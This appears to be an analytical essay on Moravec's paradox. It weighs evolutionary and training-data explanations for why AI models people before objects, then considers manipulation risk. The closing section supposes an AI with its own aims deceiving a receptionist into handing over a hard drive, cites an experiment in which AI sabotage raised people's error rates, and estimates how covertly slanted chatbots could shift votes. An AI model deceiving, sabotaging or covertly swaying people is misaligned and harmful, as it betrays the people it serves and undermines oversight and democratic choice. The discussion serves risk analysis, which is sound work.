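Some researchers think social life is the main reason primates have large brains. Nicholas Humphrey made an early case for this in 1976. In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten edited *Machiavellian Intelligence*, a book whose title became a label for the idea that primates needed intelligence to outwit one another. Biologists call this family of ideas the social intelligence hypothesis, which covers the demands of cooperation as well as forming alliances, manipulating rivals and avoiding manipulation.

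The idea is appealing because it allows for an arms race. As monkeys become cleverer, they become harder for their rivals to fool, so each gain in intelligence would create pressure for another. Finding nuts does not become harder in this way.

Robin Dunbar's version, the social brain hypothesis, rests on comparisons between primate species. For each species, Dunbar divided the size of the neocortex, a brain region involved in memory and learning, by the size of the rest of the brain. This neocortex ratio was higher in species that live in larger groups, but the share of fruit in their diet made no difference to it.

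If the need to understand other minds drove brain growth, modelling people might be the harder ability to build. That conclusion assumes that problems requiring more brain tissue are also harder for engineers. The correlation between group size and brain size may also mean either that living in large groups favours bigger brains or that bigger brains make large groups possible.

### Fruit, energy and the size of brains

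The evidence from other species has since become less clear. Alex DeCasien describes two studies with conflicting results in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other found them in species where both sexes have several mates. Both groups of researchers took their results as support for the social brain hypothesis, because each considered a different mating system the most socially complex.

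DeCasien, Williams and Higham repeated the comparison with a much larger sample of species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017). They took into account body size, diet and how closely the species were related, since close relatives tend to have similar brains whatever they eat. Diet explained differences in brain size, with fruit eaters having larger brains for their body size than leaf eaters. Group size and mating system did not explain the differences.

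Finding and eating fruit may take more thought than eating leaves, because fruit ripens in scattered places at different times and often has a tough skin. But fruit is also a richer food, and brains use a lot of energy, so fruit eaters may have larger brains partly because their diet can supply that energy. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the social explanation than for the idea that finding food was the harder mental problem.

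González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to get beyond correlations by simulating how brains grow. Each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn and remember more skills, which she uses to obtain energy. She faces four kinds of challenge:

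- alone against nature, such as finding food;
- with a partner against nature;
- alone against another individual;
- with a partner against another pair.

The researchers varied the mix of challenges, used measured figures for brains' energy use, and let the pattern of growth evolve. The mix that best reproduced modern human brains and bodies was 60 per cent alone against nature, 30 per cent with a partner against nature and 10 per cent competition between groups, with none between individuals. It produced an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the real average of about 1.3.

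These percentages are not each challenge's contribution to human brain size. In the best-fitting scenarios, only the solitary challenges against nature made brains larger. Cooperation made them smaller, because each partner could rely on the other's skill and save the energy a large brain uses. Arms races occurred in some other mixtures, but they did not lead to stable, large brains. Once everyone else had a large brain, obtaining energy could become so difficult that individuals did better to stop growing and reproduce early.

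In the commentary *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) welcomed the method but pointed out that some results depend on details such as exactly how skill improves reproduction. The model also leaves out how culture builds up over generations. This gap is serious because human-sized brains evolved in the model only when young individuals kept gaining energy at a good rate as they learned more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that learning from other people may have made this possible.

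The model is also of limited use for comparing AI abilities because it gives each individual a single stock of skill, which she uses to meet challenges from both nature and other people. It can show which challenges would make a large brain worth having, but not whether people are harder to understand than objects.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Comparing abilities is more direct than comparing brain sizes. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could already talk but were years away from school. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests.

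Ten tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved or using a stick to reach a reward. Six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or working out what a person had tried and failed to do. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Ability | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
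| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks, but their scores differed on some of them. Chimpanzees were much better at using the stick (74 per cent against 23), and children were better at working out from a noise where a reward was hidden (85 against 61). Children led on five of the six social tasks. All three species did about equally well on the sixth, which was gesturing to get a reward.

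Herrmann and colleagues argue that children have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that they use these skills to acquire most of what makes adult human thinking distinctive. This is called the cultural intelligence hypothesis. The researchers concluded that humans do not simply have more general intelligence than other apes, since that should have given the children a similar lead on the physical and social tasks.

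The size of the children's social lead depends heavily on one task. The overall score weights the three social abilities equally, but the researchers measured one of them, learning by watching, with a single task of three trials. Without that task, the children average (72 + 65) ÷ 2 = 68.5 and the chimpanzees average (57 + 40) ÷ 2 = 48.5. The lead falls from 38 points to 20, which is still substantial. Guessing could produce right answers on nine of the ten physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, so it may have hidden some differences in physical skill.

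Critics object that the children and apes differed in upbringing as well as species. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that such studies compare Western children with captive apes that have had little experience of Western ways of interacting. A German toddler has spent two years with adults who point at things and encourage imitation. Herrmann's apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, which weakens the objection but does not remove it.

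The tasks may also suit humans better than apes. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* points out that apes compete for food and have little reason to expect anyone to show them where it is. They do not reliably follow a pointing finger to hidden food without intensive experience with people. A low score could therefore reflect unfamiliarity with pointing as well as a weak grasp of other minds.

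Later studies gave the same tests to many more species. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did mostly about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, parrots matched chimpanzees on the social tests but did worse on the physical ones, although they often did no better than chance.

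These results make it harder to use the tests to work out when an ability evolved. If monkeys and ravens score about as well as apes, either the skills are widespread or the tests are too coarse to separate the species. The contrast between children and apes remains the clearest finding, but researchers have not settled how much of it comes from upbringing.

### What did it cost to add social skill?

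Suppose the contrast is real and mostly inherited. Herrmann and colleagues infer that a toddler's physical abilities are still roughly those of the ancestor that humans and chimpanzees shared about six million years ago. The special social skills must have evolved since then. Nervous systems are at least 560 million years old, so the social additions took no more than

6 ÷ 560 ≈ 1 per cent

of the time that evolution has spent on them. Dogs offer a parallel. They do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, probably because people have bred them to live in human company.

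On this reading, social skill is a fairly quick addition to a mind that can already deal with objects. But evolution already had some social ability to build on. Chimpanzees scored 40 per cent on theory of mind, and apes in the wild seem to understand something of what others want and can see. The 1 per cent therefore covers an improvement to an existing social mind. That improvement may also have required a lot more brain tissue, since human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes, although nobody knows how much of the extra tissue serves social life.

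Language models also did not start with an ape's grasp of objects. Social modelling does not depend entirely on that grasp, since GPT-4o was much better at inferring what people in stories knew than at recognizing that hidden objects still exist. If it did, developers would have to build physical reasoning first, and social modelling could follow soon afterwards. Lacking that grasp may matter more in scenes where a wall or a heavy box determines what someone can see or do.

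Herrmann and colleagues also consider a rival explanation for their results. Children beat chimpanzees on several physical tasks that involved a hidden cause, such as the one with the noise. The distinctively human ability may therefore be reasoning about hidden causes in general, including beliefs and wishes. The researchers think it plausible that this ability evolved for understanding people and was only later applied to objects. An AI that acquired it could get better at modelling people and at physical reasoning at the same time, and the question of which comes first would matter much less.

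### Why a long history need not mean a hard problem

Even if we had a reliable date for each ability, we couldn't tell from it how hard the ability was to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain why with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. In it, people each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone runs out of time, and we hear only about the rare successes.

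In one such success, the three hardest locks take about 15, 17 and 19 minutes. Nobody could tell from these times that one lock is normally 100 times as hard as another. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would seem to take about a quarter of an hour, because anyone it delayed for longer would have failed.

We would not exist if evolution had failed at any step that human intelligence requires, so the fact that human social skills evolved in the six million years since our split from chimpanzees does not prove that they were easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one extremely hard step occurred in that period, but language or theory of mind could have been that step. They call a step "hard" if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, so we cannot use their argument to determine whether an AI that persuades people is somewhat easier to build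 than a robot that folds shirts.

Abilities that evolved several times are more informative, because extraordinary luck is unlikely to recur. Octopuses, crows and elephants separately developed complex learning, memory and tool use. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Human language has evolved only once. By this measure, some physical skills look easier than the most advanced social ones. Moravec's argument implies the opposite if social skill is recent.

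The evidence is mixed, though. Crows also deceive one another to protect their food stores, so evolution has produced some social skills more than once. And there may be no second example of human-level language because humans now occupy the position that another highly intelligent species might have filled.

Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers can avoid. A cleverer animal may need more food and take longer to mature, and much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could save an enormous amount of computing by avoiding such inefficiencies, but they cannot say whether the saving would be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. With that much uncertainty, a difference in difficulty between two human abilities could easily be too small to detect.

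By Erdil's estimates, the connections in a brain could hold about 100 terabytes of information, while the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so genes cannot specify each connection. This means Moravec's description of the brain's sensory and motor regions as containing a billion years of experience cannot be literally true. Genes can supply some instincts and a design for learning, and each child has to learn the rest. A language model learns by a different method and can draw on what people have already written about one another. How hard an ability is for a model to learn therefore depends partly on its training data, however long ago the ability evolved.

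### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Moravec's original observation is also open to question. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would compare how hard each task in a broad sample is for people and for AI. Researchers instead tend to think of tasks that interest them, which are mostly easy for one and hard for the other. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.

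Researchers could create an apparent paradox by discussing some kinds of task more than others, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Half of the tasks that are easy for people are hard for AI, and so are half of those that are hard for people, so difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for AI. Now suppose researchers discuss all 200 tasks on which people and AI differ, but only ten that are easy for both and ten that are hard for both. Of the 110 tasks they discuss that are easy for people, 100 (91 per cent) are hard for AI.

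Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Abstract reasoning may have evolved recently, but it may depend on much older abilities, so engineers may not be able to build it separately. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired in the 1970s worked only in narrow worlds with fixed rules. Narayanan suggests that AI is good at chess because it can get immediate, accurate feedback on millions of moves, which is impossible for legal arguments.

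Computer vision is Narayanan's main example of how the paradox can mislead. It was a standard example of a problem easy for people and hard for AI until about 2012, when the accuracy of object recognition rose sharply. Most of the scientific ideas behind this success existed before Moravec's book came out. Narayanan warns that robotics could have a similar breakthrough, and that anyone who relies on the paradox would be unprepared for it.

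This example fits Moravec's account better than Narayanan allows. Computer vision had lacked the computing power that graphics chips later provided, and Moravec had argued that vision was hard because it needed so much of it. He also expected computers to master vision once they became fast enough. The example does refute the idea that an evolutionarily old skill must stay difficult for a long time.

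A defender of the paradox could also apply it only to things people can do, conceding that it fails as a rule about all possible tasks. This would exclude predicting hit songs, which cannot help show which human abilities machines will match first. AI researchers would still neglect tasks that are easy for both people and machines, so someone else should choose the sample. CoreCognition comes close to this because its list of abilities comes from child psychology. Models are weak on the abilities that children develop early, which fits the paradox. But the order in which children develop abilities is only a rough guide to the order in which those abilities evolved, and AI researchers still wrote the questions.

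Predictions made in advance better answer the charge that the paradox only explains past results. In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics before the work of plumbers, surgeons and car mechanics. That order has held so far. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, while general-purpose models controlling a robot still get very few dishes into a rack.

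Someone who knew nothing about evolution could have made the same forecast in 2024, when chatbots were already writing code. Mathematics and software also provide the quick feedback that Narayanan considers important, so AI's success at them does not favour either explanation. Erdil's forecast about senior managers would be a better test. He expected AI to do substantial parts of their work early, because large-scale management is new in evolutionary terms and managers differ so much in ability. But their work involves a great deal of social modelling, and it can take years to find out whether a decision was right. If AI became good at that work before it could repair a car, the order would be hard to explain by feedback alone.

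## Does training data explain the pattern better than evolution does?

An alternative to the evolutionary explanation is that models first learn whatever is most common in their training data. Language models train mainly on text, which people write for other people and often about them, and people never write down much of what everyone can see. On this view, models would have learned about people early even if social skills had evolved as long ago as eyesight.

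### Predicting text means predicting its writer

The next word of a letter is easier to guess if you know what the writer believes and wants. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that learning to predict text therefore leads a model to infer beliefs and goals. In one example, GPT-3 completed two prompts in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. The physics was the same in both, and only Pat's beliefs differed. When Pat was described as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects both objects to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and added that this is wrong.

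Andreas also invented a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each listing ten statements that its unnamed author believes. A third of the authors hold one set of beliefs, a third hold another, and a third believe everything in both sets. Andreas trained a small language model to predict the next statement. After five statements, the model's internal state revealed the type of author 98 per cent of the time.

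That is about as well as anyone could do. Suppose the two sets are equally large and do not overlap. An author who believes everything will draw the first five statements from a single set in 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 of articles, and will then look like someone who believes only that set. A perfect guesser would make no other mistakes, and would be right in

(1 + 1 + 15/16) ÷ 3 = 97.9 per cent

of articles. The model also used what it had inferred. When Andreas set its internal state to the average for one type of author, 89 per cent of the articles it wrote fitted that type.

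Andreas describes a similar result with real text. A model learned to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing their star ratings. One of its units came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92 per cent accuracy.

Inferring what a writer believes is only part of social modelling, though. Predicting text never requires a model to ask a question and wait for the answer, which may be one reason o3 asked so few questions in Moore's persuasion game.

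### What nobody bothers to write down

Reporting bias is the mismatch between what happens and what people write about. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) give the example that "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe". Writers also mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, because readers assume that a banana is yellow. Ivanova and colleagues link this bias to earlier models' weakness on physical knowledge, and models scored lowest on spatial relations in their text-only test.

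Photo captions also rarely describe where things are. Someone who posts a picture of a cat and a dog seldom mentions which is on the left. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1 per cent of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion images from the web, describe a spatial relation visible in the picture. By comparison, 3.2 per cent contain the word "black".

The researchers compared 32 versions of a model that matches images with captions, and found that larger versions trained on more data of the same kind were no better at spatial questions. Asking people for the missing information worked better. When the instructions asked them to describe what came before or after the scene, the share of captions that did so rose from 2 to 44 per cent. In a separate experiment, extra counting examples improved a model's counting by only about 4 points more than the same amount of ordinary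 data did.

Reporting bias seems to slow learning without preventing it. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that very large text-only models could overcome some of the bias about objects' typical colours that smaller models amplify. Several commercial models scored above 95 per cent on Kamath's spatial questions, which cover only whether one household object is on, under, left of or right of another. Their developers keep the training data secret, so outsiders can't tell whether size or deliberate data collection explains these scores.

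The bias should affect knowledge of people too. Writers often describe feelings but usually leave readers to work out who can see what. This fits the results of Tong and colleagues, whose models did well at identifying emotions but very badly at working out what someone else can perceive.

### How scarce is robot data?

Robot models need a different kind of example. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) explains the usual method, teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task such as folding a shirt. The robot records its camera images and joint positions, and a model learns from these recordings to predict the next movement. Collecting them takes a robot and a person's time, and the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching.

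The *Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2026) compares the 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train Meta's Llama 3 with about one million episodes in the largest robot dataset. Each episode records a whole task, so it contains much more information than a token, and the ratio of the two numbers would exaggerate the shortage of robot data.

Estimates in more comparable units still show a huge gap. *From Tokens to States* (2026) puts it at about 10,000 to 1, counting only samples that record an action and its result. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives 200,000 to 1 for the main pooled robot dataset. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), the roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view what a large vision-language model trains on, while the largest robot dataset then reported held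 about one year of data.

Companies have since collected data much faster. The RT-1 project took 17 months to collect 130,000 episodes with 13 robots, according to *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (2024). In November 2025, Generalist AI announced 270,000 hours of recorded object handling in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* and said that data no longer limited robotics. By April 2026, its *GEN-1* model had half a million hours of data, or about 57 years. That would cut Goldberg's ratio to roughly 1,750 to 1, which is still large.

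This shortage affects object handling more than physical reasoning. A model can work out which way to turn to face a kettle without being trained on motor commands. It needs pictures paired with exact positions. Captions rarely give these positions, but a computer can generate both the pictures and the positions.

### What a video leaves out

Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, including many videos of people cooking and folding laundry. A person can learn to fold a fitted sheet from one of these videos because she has hands and knows how cloth feels. A robot would have to work out precise three-dimensional movements from a flat picture. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) adds that video lacks the forces at the joints, the sense of touch and the limits of a particular robot's motors.

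Some of this can be calculated. Suppose a video shows a box sliding across a level floor at 2 metres per second and stopping after 1 metre. It slows at

2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres per second squared.

Dividing by the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8, gives a coefficient of friction of about 0.2. But the mass cancels out, so the box could weigh 5 kilograms and need a push of about 10 newtons to keep moving, or weigh 20 kilograms and need about 40.

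Models can still learn a good deal about objects from video. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that V-JEPA, a model trained to predict missing parts of videos, could tell physically possible events from impossible ones. The model had no built-in knowledge of objects, which counts against the idea that an ability this old in evolutionary terms must take a long time to evolve before it can be learned.

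Data cannot be the whole explanation either, because the learning method also mattered. V-JEPA predicts an abstract summary of the missing part of a video, while models that predicted individual pixels stayed near chance. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, questions whether video is enough.

Training on video of people helps robots, but it isn't enough on its own. NVIDIA reports that increasing first-person video of people from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled a robot model's average task completion. The method also needed matched human and robot demonstrations and further training on robots, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). General web data seem to help less. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes an experiment in which such data helped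 a robot model with unfamiliar objects but made no significant difference to its overall success.

### People on film

If training on text explains AI's early lead in modelling people, models should be worse at understanding people they can only watch, and they do seem to be. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) finds that vision models still struggle to recognize social interactions, although they do well on other visual tasks. Most improved when the researchers added simple information about how people's bodies were positioned.

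*Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) concludes that video models already contain social information but need training on human judgements before they can use it. On *SocialReasonBench* (2026), a test that uses videos of social situations, models were better at recognizing intentions and emotions than at inferring hidden social facts or what would have happened otherwise. People scored about 91 per cent.

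Models that see well in other respects have particular trouble with social scenes. A defender of Moravec could argue that any task should be harder on video because it requires vision, which is an old ability, but that does not explain why social scenes are especially hard.

### Which side gets better feedback?

After pre-training, progress depends more on feedback, which simulators can supply automatically for physical tasks. *SIMS-V* (2025) used a simulator to generate 25,000 training examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these outperformed a 72-billion-parameter model on spatial tests that used real footage.

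A simulator gives exact answers only about its own simulated world. Goldberg notes that simulation works well for robots that walk or fly but is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Newer simulators model cables, cloth and even a strawberry that deforms in a robot's grip, according to NVIDIA's *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026). For now, a simulator predicts whether a sofa fits round a corner more reliably than whether a gripper will hold a wet plate.

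On the social side, developers can collect many ratings from users, but the ratings are noisy. If 60 per cent of people prefer the better of two replies, developers need about 100 ratings to be reasonably sure that the preference isn't chance. If only 55 per cent prefer it, they need about 400. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that most users share. If most people like flattery, more ratings will only make the model more flattering.

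Real outcomes would be better feedback, but they take time. Hackenburg and colleagues waited a month in their 2025 study, and at least five months in their 2026 study, to see how much of an AI's persuasive effect had lasted. Some social feedback is faster. A negotiation ends with a price, and a persuader can ask for a new attitude rating right after the conversation. Training on simulated people would also be faster, but it has the same realism problem as testing on them.

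### An early social lead, then a catch-up?

Together, these differences predict an order. Pre-training on text should give models a lot of social knowledge early, along with the physical facts that people do write down. Further social progress should then become harder, because text is limited. Potter cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. The biggest models train on tens of trillions, and training sets have doubled about every six months. Starting from 30 trillion, using all of it would take

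log₂(300 ÷ 30) ≈ 3.3 doublings,

or about 20 months. Developers can reuse text or generate more, but neither adds much new evidence about real people.

Simulators can keep producing new rooms and objects with exact answers, so physical reasoning could start to catch up. It should catch up fastest for layouts and rigid objects, and slowest for cloth, food and anything slippery. The simulated humanoid that mastered an abacus but never loaded the washing machine fits this prediction, as does the jump in MindCube scores after targeted training. But the same training barely changed the MMSI score, so any catch-up may come one skill at a time.

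The prediction has no dates, and it depends on social feedback staying poor. That feedback could improve if a company with millions of users followed up with them months later and trained its models on the results.

### Could general-purpose models skip the robot-data shortage?

AI's reasoning about the physical world might also catch up suddenly. In an August 2026 post, Michael, who writes the blog ameliakmichael, argues that the growth of robot data may be a poor guide to future progress, because frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) could find a way round the shortage of that data.

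So far, new frontier models have helped robotics little. Robot models often include a small vision-language model, which already recognizes objects and interprets commands well enough. But Michael thinks a much more capable frontier model might build simulations so realistic that robots trained in them would need little or no real data. It might infer the movements missing from existing videos. Or it might control robots directly, perhaps with a smaller model making split-second corrections. If one of these methods worked, a robotics company could make rapid progress soon after a new model's release.

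Michael cautions that some of the necessary data may exist only in the real world, where collecting it is slow. Coding agents had not greatly accelerated robotics by August, which may be a sign of this. Robot models could also become very good through ordinary data collection first, in which case the shortcut would make little difference.

Companies are now trying all three methods. Docca describes AI agents that set up simulated training environments, a tool that turns videos of people into simulated robot demonstrations, and agents that direct NVIDIA's GR00T 2 robot model. But real examples are still necessary. GR00T 2 also learned from robot data, and its average success across 50 tasks rose from 71 per cent with one demonstration per task to 95 per cent with five.

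The best evidence concerns direct control of robots. Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that in August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could not do a set of tasks with a four-legged robot at Anthropic, which Clark co-founded. By May 2026 Opus 4.7 completed all but one in under ten minutes, although Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics. General training had evidently carried over to these physical tasks, though they required little dexterity.

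The other methods work only if a model can infer enough without touching anything. It could guess the mass of the sliding box by recognizing it as a box of books, much as GPT-5 estimated sizes from familiar objects. A rough guess is enough for pushing a box across a floor, but not for holding a thin glass without breaking it.

### Is social modelling neglected?

Social modelling might also have room to improve sharply. In *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) see a "clear underinvestment" in systems that predict social behaviour, compared with those that predict physical events. They say social behaviour is difficult to predict partly because it depends on beliefs and feelings, whereas physical outcomes are objective, and because researchers have no standard way to evaluate social predictions.

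Their evidence is a survey of research methods, not of spending, and chatbots get a lot of social training from text and users' ratings anyway. But if their claim is right, much of AI's lead in modelling people has been a by-product of learning to write. Deliberate work on predicting people could then extend that lead, and a frontier model that can build a realistic simulation of a kitchen might also build more realistic simulated people.

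Companies are paying to collect training data for physical skills. The Chinese news report *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes garment workers who earn an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing head cameras. The retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of video from up to 600,000 people in two years. That would be about 1,140 years of footage, though video doesn't record force or touch. If robots improve rapidly after an effort on this scale, it won't prove that physical skills were the easier ones to build.

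### How to tell the explanations apart

Evolution may be one cause of the data shortage, because people use old skills such as grasping without conscious thought and so can hardly describe them in writing. If the shortage is the main obstacle, models should learn old skills about as easily as recent ones once the missing data exist. If old skills are hard in themselves, models should still need far more examples to learn them. The table lists some observations that would help decide between these explanations, using the version of the evolutionary account in which human social skill is recent and therefore easy.

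| Observation | Expected if data matter most | Expected if evolution matters most | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models judge people on film instead of in text | Social lead shrinks | Social lead remains | Vision models struggle with social scenes |
| Developers train models for an old physical skill | Fast improvement | Slow improvement | Large gain on MindCube, almost none on MMSI |
| Video of people handling objects reaches millions of hours | Robots keep improving | Robots level off well below people | Gains continued up to 20,000 hours |
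| Models try a recent skill that has little data or feedback | Slow improvement | Fast improvement | METR's staff found none of the AI tests that models designed useful |

The evidence favours the data explanation, mainly because models' social skill depends so much on whether people are described in text or shown on film. The evidence is weaker for physical skills, where relevant training has produced large gains in some cases and almost none in others.

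A better experiment would start with identical untrained models and give them equal amounts of video about people and objects, with equally reliable labels. Researchers could then count how many examples the models need to reach the human baseline in each ability. JD.com's recordings might provide the material, since the company plans to film in shops, homes and warehouses, where people deal with one another and with objects.

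## What would the order mean for the risk of manipulation?

The order affects who could use AI to manipulate people, and how much an AI with aims of its own would need to manipulate them. An AI that is good with people but poor with objects can change the physical world only by getting people to act for it, while one that is good with both can act directly when that is easier.

### What each order would allow

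| | Social modelling well ahead | The two level | Physical reasoning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political actors | Hold long conversations that adapt to each voter | Also plan canvassing routes and leaflet deliveries | Plan the deliveries, but rely on people for the arguments |
| Fraudsters | Run romance and investment scams from start to finish | Also guide a victim by video to the jewellery in a wardrobe | Plan a burglary from photos, but fail to keep up a false identity |
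| Companies | Sell companions and sales agents that learn what keeps each customer talking | Sell home robots that do this while tidying up | Sell useful robots that are poor company |
| An AI with its own aims | Persuade, deceive or pay people to do physical tasks | Use people or robots, whichever is easier | Use any robots it can control, but struggle to win people over |

Fraudsters and political actors have little need for AI that can reason about the physical world, because a victim can send money from a phone and a voter can change her mind without anyone moving an object. How well AI models people matters much more to them than whether it is better or worse at physical reasoning.

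The order matters most for an AI with its own aims. Suppose those aims require removing a hard drive from an office. If the AI cannot direct a robot, it might tell the receptionist that a manager has asked for the drive. She could refuse, ring the manager, or remember the request when someone investigates. If the AI could direct a robot, it would have nobody to persuade and perhaps no witness. Manipulation is therefore most useful to such an AI when its social modelling is well ahead of its physical reasoning, but the AI may be more dangerous overall when its physical reasoning has caught up.

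An AI with poor social skills could still do harm, since with money it could hire a courier without deceiving anyone. An AI can also use people without changing their opinions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes an experiment in which AI sabotage raised the error rate of 108 people by 40 percentage points within half an hour.

Today's models only partly fit the first case, because they persuade mainly by presenting many facts and are still unreliable at working out what a particular person knows or wants. A system that modelled people much better might also be better at making them want to keep talking to it.

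### From one conversation to a population

A large persuasive effect in an experiment can mean a tiny effect on a country. Suppose a group secretly slants the answers of popular chatbots towards one side of a ballot measure a month before the vote. The average shift among all adults is then

reach × willingness to talk × immediate effect × share that lasts × share left after rival messages.

Reach is the share of adults who might ask a chatbot about the measure. About half of American adults used chatbots, and about 42 per cent of those users searched for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. That gives a reach of 0.5 × 0.42 = 21 per cent.

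For the immediate effect, the 2026 experiments with debaters suggest 12.9 points. About 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month in the 2025 experiments. The other two figures are guesses: that one in ten of the people within reach would discuss the measure at length, and that rival messages would cancel half of what remained. The result is

0.21 × 0.10 × 12.9 × 0.40 × 0.50 ≈ 0.05 points on a 100-point scale.

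Attitude points are not votes, but if a one-point shift changed the vote of one person in 100, the campaign would switch about 540 votes per million. Each switch subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the margin would change by about 0.1 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close contest.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

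| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Resulting shift (points) | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to talk | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.005 to 0.27 | 50 |
| Reach | 2% | 21% | 50% | 0.005 to 0.13 | 25 |
| Share that lasts | 15% | 40% | 100% | 0.020 to 0.14 | 7 |
| Share left after rival messages | 25% | 50% | 100% | 0.027 to 0.11 | 4 |
| Immediate effect (points) | 8.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 0.036 to 0.07 | 2 |

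The low figure for reach is for a campaign that has to attract people to its own chatbot, and the high figure includes everyone who uses any chatbot. A conversation on polling day would keep its full effect, while one five to ten months earlier would keep about 15 per cent of it. The immediate effects range from a typical result in the 2025 experiments to the estimate for the best combination of model, prompt and training.

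Willingness to talk affects the estimate most because it has the widest plausible range. The assumptions are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them would double the result. The immediate effect, which researchers have measured most carefully, matters least. The shift would be about 4 points, enough to swing many elections, if every assumption took its high value, and less than 0.0001 points if every assumption took its low value.

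*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) also identifies exposure as the bottleneck. It separates receiving a message from accepting it, and estimates that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The paper concluded that chatbots probably did not pose a substantial threat to democracies in 2025, because it was hard to get enough people to talk to them, but that the risk would grow as more people used them.

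The estimated shift would triple if better social modelling made people three times as willing to talk, but it would grow by only 23 per cent if the immediate effect rose from 12.9 to 15.9 points. An AI that people like and trust could therefore have more political influence than one that argues better.

The estimate could be too high, because people who choose to discuss a ballot measure at length may already have firm views, which would make the immediate effect smaller. It could also be too low, because some kinds of influence need no political conversation. In another experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 1,506 people wrote about social media with help from a biased AI, and their expressed beliefs moved 13 points in its direction. Fewer than 30 per cent noticed the bias. If a biased writing assistant can do this, AI influence isn't limited to people who are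 willing to talk to it about politics.

### Cheap conversations and small models

Much of the concern is about who can get a persuasive AI. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 showed that post-training can make a small model as persuasive as a much larger one. A company can close the account of someone who misuses its chatbot, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

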